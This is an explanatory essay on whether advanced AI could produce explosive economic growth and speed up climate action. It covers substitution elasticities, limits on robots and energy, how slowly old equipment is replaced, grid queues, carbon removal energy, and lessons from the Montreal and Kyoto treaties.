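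In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress within a decade, even though research needs experiments. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly while particle physics made little progress. AI could also do the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. People could run more experiments under AI direction, and robots could later take over this work.

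They calculate that making a century of progress in ten years would take roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold, far more than this requires. To allow for the physical side of research, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in AI effort.

That allowance is sufficient only if thinking can replace physical inputs quite easily. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse set the elasticity of substitution between the two at exactly one, with physical inputs making up 30% of research. At that value, more thinking can increase research effort without limit, even if laboratories and equipment stay fixed. Below one there is a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite thinking would multiply research effort by only 3.3, and reaching 600 would require an elasticity of at least about 0.84.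 In another footnote, they concede that if research depends on experiments done in sequence, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

The same is true of the whole economy. The next table assumes that AI provides an unlimited supply of half of all inputs while the other half stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Who uses it | Largest possible increase in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
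| 0.2 | Later version of Jones and Tonetti, according to Bayesian Investor | 1.2 times |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 1.3 times |
| 0.6 | Kording and Marinescu | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | Nobody here, but close to one | 512 times |
| 1 | MacAskill and Moorhouse, for research only | No limit |

Studies usually find elasticities of substitution between people and machines of 0.3 to 0.7, which supports the economists. But those studies cover machines that could not think. The best evidence would come from measuring how much more companies produce when they already have abundant AI and add more of it, but no equipment or staff.

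Robots may also need much more computing power than chatbots, which would delay the end of human labour. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which physical tasks take ten million times as much computation as cognitive ones. In this example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These figures are based on rough guesses and assume that computing power grows by only 22% a year. If it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as AI computing capacity has recently, the same calculation would give about 2 and 15 years.

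### What robots, energy and materials would have to do

Once machines do all the work, an economy grows by using part of its output to build more machines:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out

In Jones and Tonetti's model, society invests 20% of its output, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. This gives 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 3% growth. Full automation would therefore not cause explosive growth by itself. Even if society invested half of its output, each dollar of capital would have to produce 70 cents a year for the economy to grow by 30%. Today's 40 cents also includes the contribution of human workers, whom additional machines would have to replace. Robots would have to become much cheaper and more productive, which is what optimists expect AI researchers to achieve.

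Building enough robots seems difficult but possible. Making a billion in ten years would require an average of 100 million a year, almost 200 times the roughly 542,000 new industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted in 2024. But carmakers already produce more than 90 million vehicles a year, and a humanoid robot uses far less material than a car. If each robot drew 500 watts around the clock, a billion would use about 4,400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly a seventh of what the world generates now. The data centres running their AI would need additional electricity.

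Sustained 30% growth is much harder, because it would multiply output by almost 14 in a decade. If energy use grew in proportion, the world would have to double its electricity supply about every two and a half years. At the 2024 growth rate, doubling would take around 17 years. Sunlight is plentiful, but people or robots would have to build the panels, grids and storage. New mines are also slow to open, taking more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production, according to an International Energy Agency estimate.

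Robots could dig and build faster than people, and AI could find better ore deposits or design motors that need fewer rare metals. Permits and finance take up some of the 16 years, and governments and investors could speed these up. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will remain after 2030 but expects them to be things like energy instead of human labour. The explosive scenario is therefore possible, but the physical economy would have to grow far faster than it ever has, and AI would have to be effective at mining and construction as well as research.

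### What AI has changed so far

Software development is a good place to look for weak links because AI is very good at writing code. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Kwa, the METR researcher, concluded only that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve.

Weak links could produce a gap like this. Suppose writing code took 57% of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, while choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them took as long as before. A project would then take half as long, and even instantaneous coding would shorten it by only 57%. This illustration is rough, because the 57% is chosen to fit the gap and producing more code is not the same as coding faster. AI can also learn to do some of the other steps, which would remove those weak links.

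Kording and Marinescu cite experiments and case studies in which generative AI raised productivity by 15 to 56% in particular kinds of work. Early studies of the wider economy found much smaller gains. In a national survey from the second half of 2024, Americans who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it. Low uptake explains part of the difference. The rest could be because AI helped with only a few tasks. Someone who did one task 50% faster would save 5.4% overall if that task took up about a sixth of the week. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so the gains are probably larger now.

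Businesses have found chatbots easier to introduce than to build into their work. A 2025 report that Kording and Marinescu cite found that 40% of firms had introduced general-purpose language models, but only 5% had succeeded with AI tools made for their own business. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* points out that earlier technological revolutions showed up in economic data only years or decades later, once businesses had changed how they worked.

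AI still seems to be spreading much faster than electric motors did. But a company that gives its staff chatbots and leaves the rest of its work unchanged is like the factory owner who used an electric motor to turn the old shaft. The company can reorganise without putting up a new building, so larger gains may take much less than 40 years.

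## Whether climate change waits on invention or deployment

American factories gained little from electric motors until their owners replaced the old buildings. Stopping climate change requires replacing far more, because most of the world's power stations, furnaces, boilers, vehicles and aircraft burn fossil fuels. Solar panels, wind turbines, electric cars and heat pumps can already do much of this work. A superintelligence would help more if the rest of the work depended on new ideas than if the main delays were in raising money, getting permits and waiting for old machines to wear out.

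### Emissions and warming in 2026

Every year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' climate plans with the cuts they would have to make. In October it put greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The total counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Growth in emissions has slowed but hasn't clearly stopped. It averaged 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and has been 0.8% a year since 2016.

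Most greenhouse gas emissions are carbon dioxide. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil sources in 2026, 0.4% less than the year before. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the carbon dioxide total to 43.3 billion. The fall in fossil emissions may not be real, because Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% drop to a 0.6% rise. Part of the fall came from the conflict with Iran, which made oil scarce and probably explains most of a 1.9% drop in emissions from oil. That reduction took no new technology, and it could disappear when oil gets cheaper.

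At the current rate, people will emit enough carbon dioxide within four years to warm the planet by 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers exceeding that limit unavoidable. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects at least 2.4°C, according to Evans's *IEA* (2026). The two organisations make different assumptions about policy, and UNEP's figures include a larger safety margin.

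UNEP's best scenario requires emissions cuts of 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040, all compared with 2025. A 45% cut in ten years means a fall of almost 6% every year. In 2020, when lockdowns sharply reduced travel, fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5%. Even if countries fully carried out their latest pledges, emissions would fall by only 11 to 15% by 2035, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

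### What is already on sale

In 2021 John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, told the BBC that half of the cuts in the coming decades would come from technologies "we don't yet have", according to Grist's *New IEA report spells out what it'll take*. In the IEA's first plan for reaching net zero emissions by 2050, published that week, almost half of the cuts in 2050 came from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. This only partly supported Kerry's claim, because prototypes already exist and the IEA expected nearly all the cuts before 2030 to come from products on sale. In the IEA's 2023 update, the share of the 2050 cuts from such prototypes and demonstrations had fallen to about 35%.

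The IEA's 2025 plan seems to rely even less on exotic technology. Hauber (2026) calculates that renewable energy, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency provide over 82% of its emissions cuts, and carbon capture less than 5%. But these categories don't show how ready the technologies are. "Electrification" includes electric cars, which are already on sale, and industrial furnaces that hardly anyone makes yet. The 2023 figure is therefore still the better guide, and it suggests that products on sale could make roughly two-thirds of the cuts needed by mid-century and nearly all of those needed in the next few years. In the foreword to *World Energy Outlook* (2025), IEA director Fatih Birol called the options for substantial cuts "well understood and, in many cases, cost effective".

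Some of these products are selling very fast. According to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, solar panels and batteries reached, five years early, the installation rates that the 2021 plan required for 2030. Energy efficiency has fallen behind the plan, although insulation and efficient motors are among the oldest technologies in it. According to the IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration*, the world added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, yet renewables and nuclear power met only about 60% of the increase in electricity demand. Their output would have had to grow about two-thirds faster to keep other power generation from rising.

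The most direct evidence on invention and deployment comes from the IEA, which tracks 640 energy technologies and rates each on a scale from first concept to widespread use. In the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), Leonardo Paoli and colleagues report that about 40% of the designs not yet on sale have moved up at least one step since 2020. Only 20% of the technologies already on sale in 2020 have moved further. About 115 technologies are now on sale but hardly used, and almost 80 of these have been available for more than five years.

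Paoli and colleagues mainly blame a lack of dependable customers. A factory that can release its carbon dioxide for free gains nothing from capturing it. Landlords pay for insulation, but tenants get the savings on heating. Electricity regulators want no risk of blackouts, so they prefer older equipment to newer kinds that engineers have already proven.

This suggests that energy technologies are developed faster than they are adopted, but the list counts technologies rather than tonnes of emissions. Some of the 115 may be unpopular because they are too expensive or not very good, and better engineering could fix that. The two stages also overlap. Lithium-ion batteries improved most after governments created a market for electric cars, because companies then had a reason to pay for research.

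### Cuts that need new technology

Steel and cement are difficult to make without emissions because some of the carbon dioxide comes from the chemistry of the process. Most steel starts in a blast furnace, where carbon from coal removes the oxygen from iron ore, forming carbon dioxide. Each tonne of this steel releases about two tonnes of the gas. Hydrogen can remove the oxygen instead, forming water, and a pilot plant in Sweden has made steel this way. If the hydrogen is made from water with electricity, the process uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours per tonne of steel. Replacing all the world's blast furnaces with this process would therefore require about a seventh of the world's current electricity generation.

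Cement makers heat limestone until it breaks down:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

When limestone is heated to make cement, 44% of its weight leaves as carbon dioxide, however clean the source of heat. Factories can capture the gas, and one in Brevik, Norway, has captured about half of its emissions since 2025. A chemist might also find a cheap binder that needs no limestone. Ideas are therefore valuable, but builders would want to know that the new material lasts for decades before they used it in a bridge.

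A kilogram of jet fuel stores about 40 times as much energy as a kilogram of good batteries. Electric motors waste less energy than jet engines, but eliminating emissions from long flights would still require far better batteries or a clean liquid fuel. Chemists can make such a fuel from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, and it works in today's engines, but it costs several times as much as ordinary jet fuel.

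Microbes in the stomachs of cattle produce methane as they digest grass. A feed additive already on sale reduces a dairy cow's methane by roughly 30%, but the cow needs it every day, which is impractical for herds that graze over large areas. Researchers are working on a vaccine against the microbes. Like a single-dose malaria vaccine, it would make delivery much easier and could save years of deployment.

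Companies in these industries do relatively little research. Cement and steel firms spend a 20 to 70% smaller share of their revenue on it than carmakers and renewable energy companies, and airlines and shipping companies have cut their share over the past decade, according to Oil Review Middle East's *IEA report highlights role of innovation in advancing energy goals*. More research would probably pay off. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) cites evaluations of American public research programmes which found benefits of at least three times the cost.

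The scarcity claim is strongest for this part of the problem. AI could test millions of possible binders, catalysts and battery materials in simulation and send only the best to a laboratory. But somebody would still have to build pilot plants and then full-sized ones. Only 3% of the technologies on the IEA's list moved up two steps in five years.

### How long old equipment lasts

Even a perfect invention spreads slowly if people buy it only when their old equipment wears out. Cars last about 15 to 20 years, airliners about 25, and blast furnaces and cement kilns about 40. Suppose that all equipment lasts 30 years, that owners replace an equal share of it each year, and that from some date every new purchase is clean. Then:

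share of old equipment still running = 1 − (years since that date ÷ 30)

After 15 years, half of the old equipment is still in use. The next table assumes that all equipment bought from the start of 2026 was clean, which is not the case.

| By the end of | Cut in UNEP's best scenario | Old equipment replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 18% | 17% |
| 2035 | 45% | 33% |
| 2040 | 69% | 50% |

Total emissions would fall by less than the last column suggests, because fossil carbon dioxide is only about two-thirds of the total. Replacing a third of the equipment that produces it would cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 22% by 2035, half the cut in UNEP's scenario. To make up the rest, countries would have to scrap some equipment early or make faster cuts elsewhere. For example, permanent deforestation releases about 3.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and stopping it doesn't require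 waiting for equipment to wear out.

In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power plants, factories, vehicles and other equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for their normal lifetimes. That is over four times the 150 billion tonnes people can now emit before warming reaches 1.5°C, though people have since retired some of that equipment and built more.

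Greater intelligence would ease this limit in two ways. One is to make clean equipment so cheap that owners scrap working machines. Suppose electricity from a coal plant costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, including 4 cents for coal and daily running. Someone building a new plant will choose solar power with storage once it costs less than 7 cents. But an owner who has already paid to build a coal plant will switch only if solar with storage costs less than 4 cents.

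The other way is to invent something that works with old equipment. A cheap synthetic fuel could cut emissions from every existing airliner without replacing any of them, and a carbon capture unit can fit onto an existing kiln. These inventions could save decades, but companies would have to build a new fuel industry and find enough clean electricity to run it, since making synthetic fuel takes roughly twice as much energy as the fuel contains.

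### Waiting for grids and permits

Renewable capacity has to grow almost fourfold by 2035 in the scenario described in the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*. Most of the new capacity needs a grid connection. Before approving one, the grid operator simulates how the new plant would affect nearby power lines and works out which upgrades the developer has to pay for.

At the end of 2024, power projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid in the United States, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The country's existing power plants have a combined capacity of about 1,300 gigawatts. A typical project completed between 2018 and 2024 took more than four years to go from connection request to operation, compared with less than two years for one completed between 2000 and 2007.

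Of the capacity that applied to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was operating by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77%. This is partly because some developers apply in several places to see where connecting is cheapest, so the queue exaggerates how much clean power is ready to build. These speculative applications also slow down serious ones, because each withdrawal can force the grid operator to redo its calculations for other projects.

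AI should be good at these calculations, and PJM, the largest American grid operator, started working with Google in 2025 to use AI in processing applications. If studies took up half of a four-year wait, making them instantaneous would cut the wait to two years. AI can also help operators send more power through existing lines, for example by calculating how much the lines can safely carry in cold or windy weather. The IEA estimated in 2025 that such tools could free as much as 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide. That is less than a quarter of the renewable capacity added that year.

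New transmission lines are harder to speed up. They take four to eight years in rich countries, according to the IEA, partly because transformers and cables are in short supply. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico towards California, took about 17 years from proposal to construction. An AI could draft the environmental studies for such a line in a day and suggest a route with fewer objections, but the line would still need approval from landowners, agencies and courts.

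Grid operators could also change their rules. Texas connects power plants sooner than most of the United States because it lets them start before every grid upgrade is finished and has them cut output when lines are full. In 2025 Britain's operator moved projects that were ready to build to the front of a queue of more than 700 gigawatts. Other operators already know about both methods. Greater intelligence would therefore ease the engineering part of the limit on connections but leave the need for permission mostly unchanged.

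### The energy needed to remove carbon dioxide

If warming exceeds 1.5°C, bringing it back down means taking carbon dioxide out of the air. WRI's *Statement* (2026) notes that UNEP expects this to require "a major scale-up" of removal. At current rates, five years of emissions add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the 2026 rate total about 217 billion tonnes. If removal cools the planet as much as emission warms it, removing 10 billion tonnes a year more than is still being emitted would lower the temperature by 0.1°C in about 22 years. Returning from 1.7 or 1.8°C to 1.5°C would take roughly 43 to 65 years. Cuts in methane could shorten this.

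Physics sets a minimum for the energy required. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.043% of the air, and separating a mixture takes energy for the same reason that gases mix by themselves. For each mole of gas, a standard quantity of molecules, the minimum is:

energy = R × T × ln(1 ÷ share of carbon dioxide in the air)

Here R is the gas constant, 8.314, and T is the temperature in kelvins, about 298 on a warm day. This gives roughly 19,200 joules per mole, or 0.44 gigajoules per tonne. A plant that captures half of the carbon dioxide in the air passing through it needs slightly more, about 0.45 gigajoules per tonne, because the remaining carbon dioxide becomes more dilute. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year would therefore take at least 1,250 terawatt-hours, or about 4% of the electricity the world generates.

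Based on early plants and engineering designs, the IEA estimated in 2022 that machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air need 5.5 to 9.5 gigajoules per tonne, mostly as heat. That is 12 to 21 times the minimum. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year would take about 15,000 to 26,000 terawatt-hours. The upper figure is more than four-fifths of the energy in the world's annual electricity supply.

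A coal plant emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity it generates, and capturing that tonne from the air would take 1.5 to 2.6 megawatt-hours of energy. Clean electricity therefore does more good replacing the coal plant than removing its emissions from the air.

No intelligence could lower the 0.45-gigajoule minimum, but better designs could bring real machines much closer to it. Some methods also remove carbon dioxide without buying energy to purify it. Trees use sunlight to take it from the air, and certain crushed rocks react with it by themselves, though people have to mine, grind and spread them. These methods fit Amodei's point that intelligence finds ways around obstacles. But trees need land, and planting forests currently offsets only about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation.

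Carbon removal would be hard to scale up even if the energy were cheap. Each year, new removal methods, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, or under 2.2 million tonnes of CO2, according to the Global Carbon Budget. Reaching 10 billion tonnes a year would require growth of more than 4,500-fold, which would take about 25 years at 40% a year, close to the pace at which solar capacity grew between 2000 and 2020. The IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)* calls these technologies "still unproven at scale" and gives priority to rapid emissions cuts that reduce the need for them.

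### What AI could save and what it uses

Two studies from 2025 estimate how much AI could help limit climate change. *Green and intelligent*, by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, models how much faster cleaner alternatives might spread with AI's help in electricity, meat and dairy, and passenger cars. The IEA estimated the savings if companies throughout the energy system widely adopted existing uses of AI, such as tuning factory equipment and planning routes.

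| | Stern and colleagues | IEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible cut in 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes | About 1.4 billion tonnes |
| Data centre emissions in 2035 | 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes |

To be on track for UNEP's best scenario in 2035, countries would have to cut emissions by 16 billion tonnes more than they have pledged. The savings from AI that Stern and colleagues estimate would cover 20 to 34% of this gap, and those the IEA estimates would cover about 9%, before subtracting AI's own emissions. The contribution could be smaller, because some of the savings might only help countries meet their existing pledges.

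Stern and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Electricity contributes 1.8 billion tonnes, assuming AI raises the output of a given amount of solar and wind capacity by up to 20%. Better forecasts and siting might achieve some of that, but AI can't increase the available sunlight. Food contributes 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes, a range that accounts for almost all of the difference between the low and high totals. The high figure assumes that alternatives replace up to half of meat and dairy by 2035. AI could help make the alternatives taste better, but reaching that figure also depends on people wanting to eat them.

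The IEA's estimate assumes less about technology than the other estimate, since it includes only existing uses of AI, but it assumes more about adoption. The IEA warned that nothing guaranteed the widespread use it had assumed. People could also drive more or use more heating if these became cheaper. Neither estimate includes inventions that a superintelligence might make, such as a new cement or a far better battery, so neither shows the most that AI could achieve.

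AI's own footprint is easier to measure. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and the IEA projected about 945 for 2030. Most of this growth comes from AI. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) reported that data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. These projections may be too low because AI companies have been adding chips so fast.

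Still, the direct effect of data centres on the climate seems small. At 1.6 billion tonnes a year, the top of Stern and colleagues' range, ten years of data centre emissions would warm the planet by less than 0.01°C. Delaying other climate action by five years because people expect AI to solve the problem could add about 0.1°C.

### Whether to wait for AI

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that AI would increase fossil fuel use and emissions in the short term but speed up investment in sustainable energy later, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈：美国真正该担心的，不是中国模型更强*. He considers AI the best opportunity to reverse climate change and wants people to embrace it.

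Huang's advice could be right even though his company profits from it. Technology companies can pay more for clean power than most customers, and their early orders could help make new reactors or geothermal plants cheaper, as demand for satellites did for solar cells. Data centres that run on gas don't help in this way, and each new gas plant may stay in use for 30 years or more. Whether his prediction comes true therefore depends on how the companies power the data centres they build now.

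In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat. He thinks this would make tackling climate change "far less costly and disruptive" and remove many objections to climate policy, though he acknowledges that technology isn't the only obstacle. The spread of solar power supports him, since people who don't care about the climate also buy cheap panels. Insulation is a counterexample, because it often saves money and many people still don't install it.

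In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Alex Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, imagines a superintelligence built in 2035 at a cost of $15 trillion. When asked how to decarbonise, it replies that people have had the plan since the early 2020s and that it requires more than $6 trillion of investment a year. Friedman concludes that climate change is a problem of willpower, not information. He would prefer the United States to tax carbon and modernise its grid, and he cites Uruguay, whose grid runs almost entirely on renewable energy.

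Some technologies are already on sale but hardly used, and this evidence supports Friedman, at least for the next decade. But the machine he imagines only repeats the existing plan, while Amodei expects AI to find a cheaper one. If research cut the cost from $6 trillion a year to $3 trillion, the same willpower would achieve much more. Friedman also writes that even nuclear fusion could not solve the problem once the world has passed critical tipping points. That may be true of a collapsing ice sheet, but for most other damage, UNEP stresses that every additional fraction of a degree matters, so late help would still reduce the harm.

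In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would arrive in time to help. They call the expectation that AI companies will soon build it "baseless", because nobody can say exactly how to do so. They also warn that the race to build AGI could hasten catastrophic climate change, since they expect fossil fuels to supply most of AI's additional energy.

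They go too far in calling the expectation baseless. AI has recently settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and the tasks it can complete are getting longer every few months. They also write that AI will use 3% of the world's energy by 2030. The IEA's projection of just under 3% is for electricity, which supplies only about a fifth of the energy people use, and it covers all data centres, not just AI. The IEA expected renewables to meet nearly half of the data centres' additional demand.

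Their point about timing holds up better, even if they are wrong about AGI. Imagine the best case, in which a superintelligence exists at the start of 2029 and immediately produces perfect designs, and factories switch to them in only two years. Even if every purchase is clean from 2031, owners will have replaced only 17% of their old equipment by the end of 2035 and a third by 2040. Most of the cuts needed before then have to come from things people can already buy. A superintelligence could do more for the second half of the century, when the world will need clean cement, clean aviation fuel and perhaps billions of tonnes of carbon removal a year.

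A better invention and a stronger policy can have the same effect on a buyer's choice. At $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, capturing the gas from making a tonne of cement might cost about $60. Research could cut that cost to nearly zero, or a government could charge factories $100 for every tonne of the gas they release, so that capturing it costs no more than releasing it. With the charge, a home containing 20 tonnes of cement would cost about $1,200 more. Research might take decades and might fail, while a parliament could pass the tax this year, though its country's cement makers would lose sales to countries without one.

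## Treaties on ozone and climate

A country that taxes its own cement makers pays the full cost of the tax, but the whole world shares the benefit of a cooler climate. This is a collective-action problem, in which all countries would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the cost to others. By the 1980s scientists had identified two such problems in the atmosphere. Industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and greenhouse gases were warming the planet. Governments have since almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy ozone, but greenhouse gas emissions are still close to their record high.

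### What a country gains from its own cuts

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of harm worldwide, close to the $190 that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2023. A country that bears a tenth of the harm gains $20 from each tonne it doesn't emit. Even without a treaty, it will therefore make any cut that costs less than $20 a tonne. Cuts that cost between $20 and $200 a tonne would benefit the world, but the country would lose money by making them alone.

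In this example, ten such countries each decide whether to cut one tonne at a cost of $100. The table shows what one of them gains or loses.

| | The other nine cut | The other nine don't cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This country cuts | +$100 | −$80 |
| This country doesn't cut | +$180 | $0 |

The country is $80 better off if it doesn't cut, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, each gets nothing, when each could have had $100 if they had all cut. Nobody has made a mistake, so smarter leaders facing the same costs would do the same unless they could make a binding agreement.

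If an engineer finds a way to make the cut for $15, each country gains $5 by cutting, even if nobody else does, and no treaty is needed. Invention can therefore partly replace agreement, as cheap solar panels have begun to do for electricity. It can't replace agreement completely, because most countries bear far less than a tenth of the harm. A country that bears 1% avoids only $2 of harm for each tonne it cuts. Many cuts also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air from burning less coal, which make it worthwhile for a country to pay more than its share of the climate harm alone would justify.

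### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They did this mainly by reasoning from known chemistry, before anyone had observed the damage.

The treaty took another 13 years. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) describes how Americans more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays and how the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments thought the science too speculative, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. Then, in 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Molina and Rowland's theory had not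 predicted this hole. Its discovery changed the politics of the negotiations and seems to have persuaded governments where the theory, though sound, had failed to.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. The EPA had estimated what this would mean for the United States, in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | All countries follow the treaty |
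| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer and cataracts. The economist Scott Barrett pointed out that, on these figures, the United States would have gained by acting alone. Even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits 60-fold, the cuts would still have been worth making. As measured in the earlier example, the cost was far below the level at which a country needs a treaty.

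The EPA may well have overestimated the benefits. Sunstein takes from Barrett a rougher estimate of about $1.1 trillion for the whole world up to 2060, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. The EPA counted deaths up to 2165, which explains some of the difference. But even the lower estimate is almost five times the worldwide cost of $235 billion.

If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. By 2100, emissions from other countries would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if the United States had done nothing. It therefore needed other countries to cut their emissions too, but some of them had less to gain. Ozone loss causes skin cancer mainly in people with light skin, and developing countries wanted cheap refrigerators. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and a fund helped pay for their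 transition.

The treaty also had trade penalties. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with non-members. Each country that joined made staying outside more expensive for the rest. The penalties also made it harder for CFC producers to undo the cuts by moving their factories to non-member countries. Barrett gives enforcement more credit than Sunstein does. Self-interest can explain why the United States cut early, but payments and penalties probably better explain why countries with little to gain also joined.

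The costs were low because companies could develop substitutes. In 1986 the American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had made enough progress on substitutes to support international limits, after years of lobbying against strict controls. This progress made an agreement easier to reach, but the prospect of a treaty also gave DuPont more reason to develop substitutes, since a treaty would create a worldwide market for them. A brilliant chemist could have found the same molecules in 1975, but a company would have had little reason to manufacture them while CFCs were cheaper and legal.

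### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

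The size of the ozone hole over Antarctica varies a lot with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds. The hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

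Factories are still allowed to use ozone-destroying substances as ingredients for other chemicals. Scientists used to assume that 0.5% of the amount produced for this purpose escaped. Reimann (2026) puts the figure at about 3.6%. Leaks at that rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by around seven years.

The treaty has also become a climate treaty. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce HFCs too, and world production and consumption of them peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In November 2026, members agreed to provide $695 million from 2027 to 2029 for the fund that helps developing countries.

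### From Kyoto to Antalya

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate treaty with numerical targets, had a much worse balance of costs and benefits for the United States than the ozone treaty. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose by complying even if everyone else complied too. Cutting carbon dioxide meant changing the whole energy supply, whereas spray cans had been easy to give up. China and India had no targets, and the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

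Sunstein stresses that these studies explain the American decision but don't necessarily justify it, since other economists expected far more damage from warming. Even under those higher estimates, though, each country would have borne only part of the damage. Kyoto also had no trade penalties, and Canada left without penalty in 2011 when it was about to miss its target.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol had met their targets for 2008 to 2012, nine of them by buying emission credits from others. Sunstein had expected widespread non-compliance. The targets were easy to meet partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed and a financial crisis had reduced emissions. Meanwhile, emissions grew quickly in China, which had no target.

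Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Almost every country joined. The collective-action problem suggests that countries will mostly pledge what they want to do anyway. Projected warming this century has still fallen, from 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement to 2.6–2.8°C now. Some of this progress came from cheaper technology and would have happened without the agreement, but nobody has reliably separated the agreement's effect from that of technology. The agreement may also have sped up the technology by convincing investors that demand would grow.

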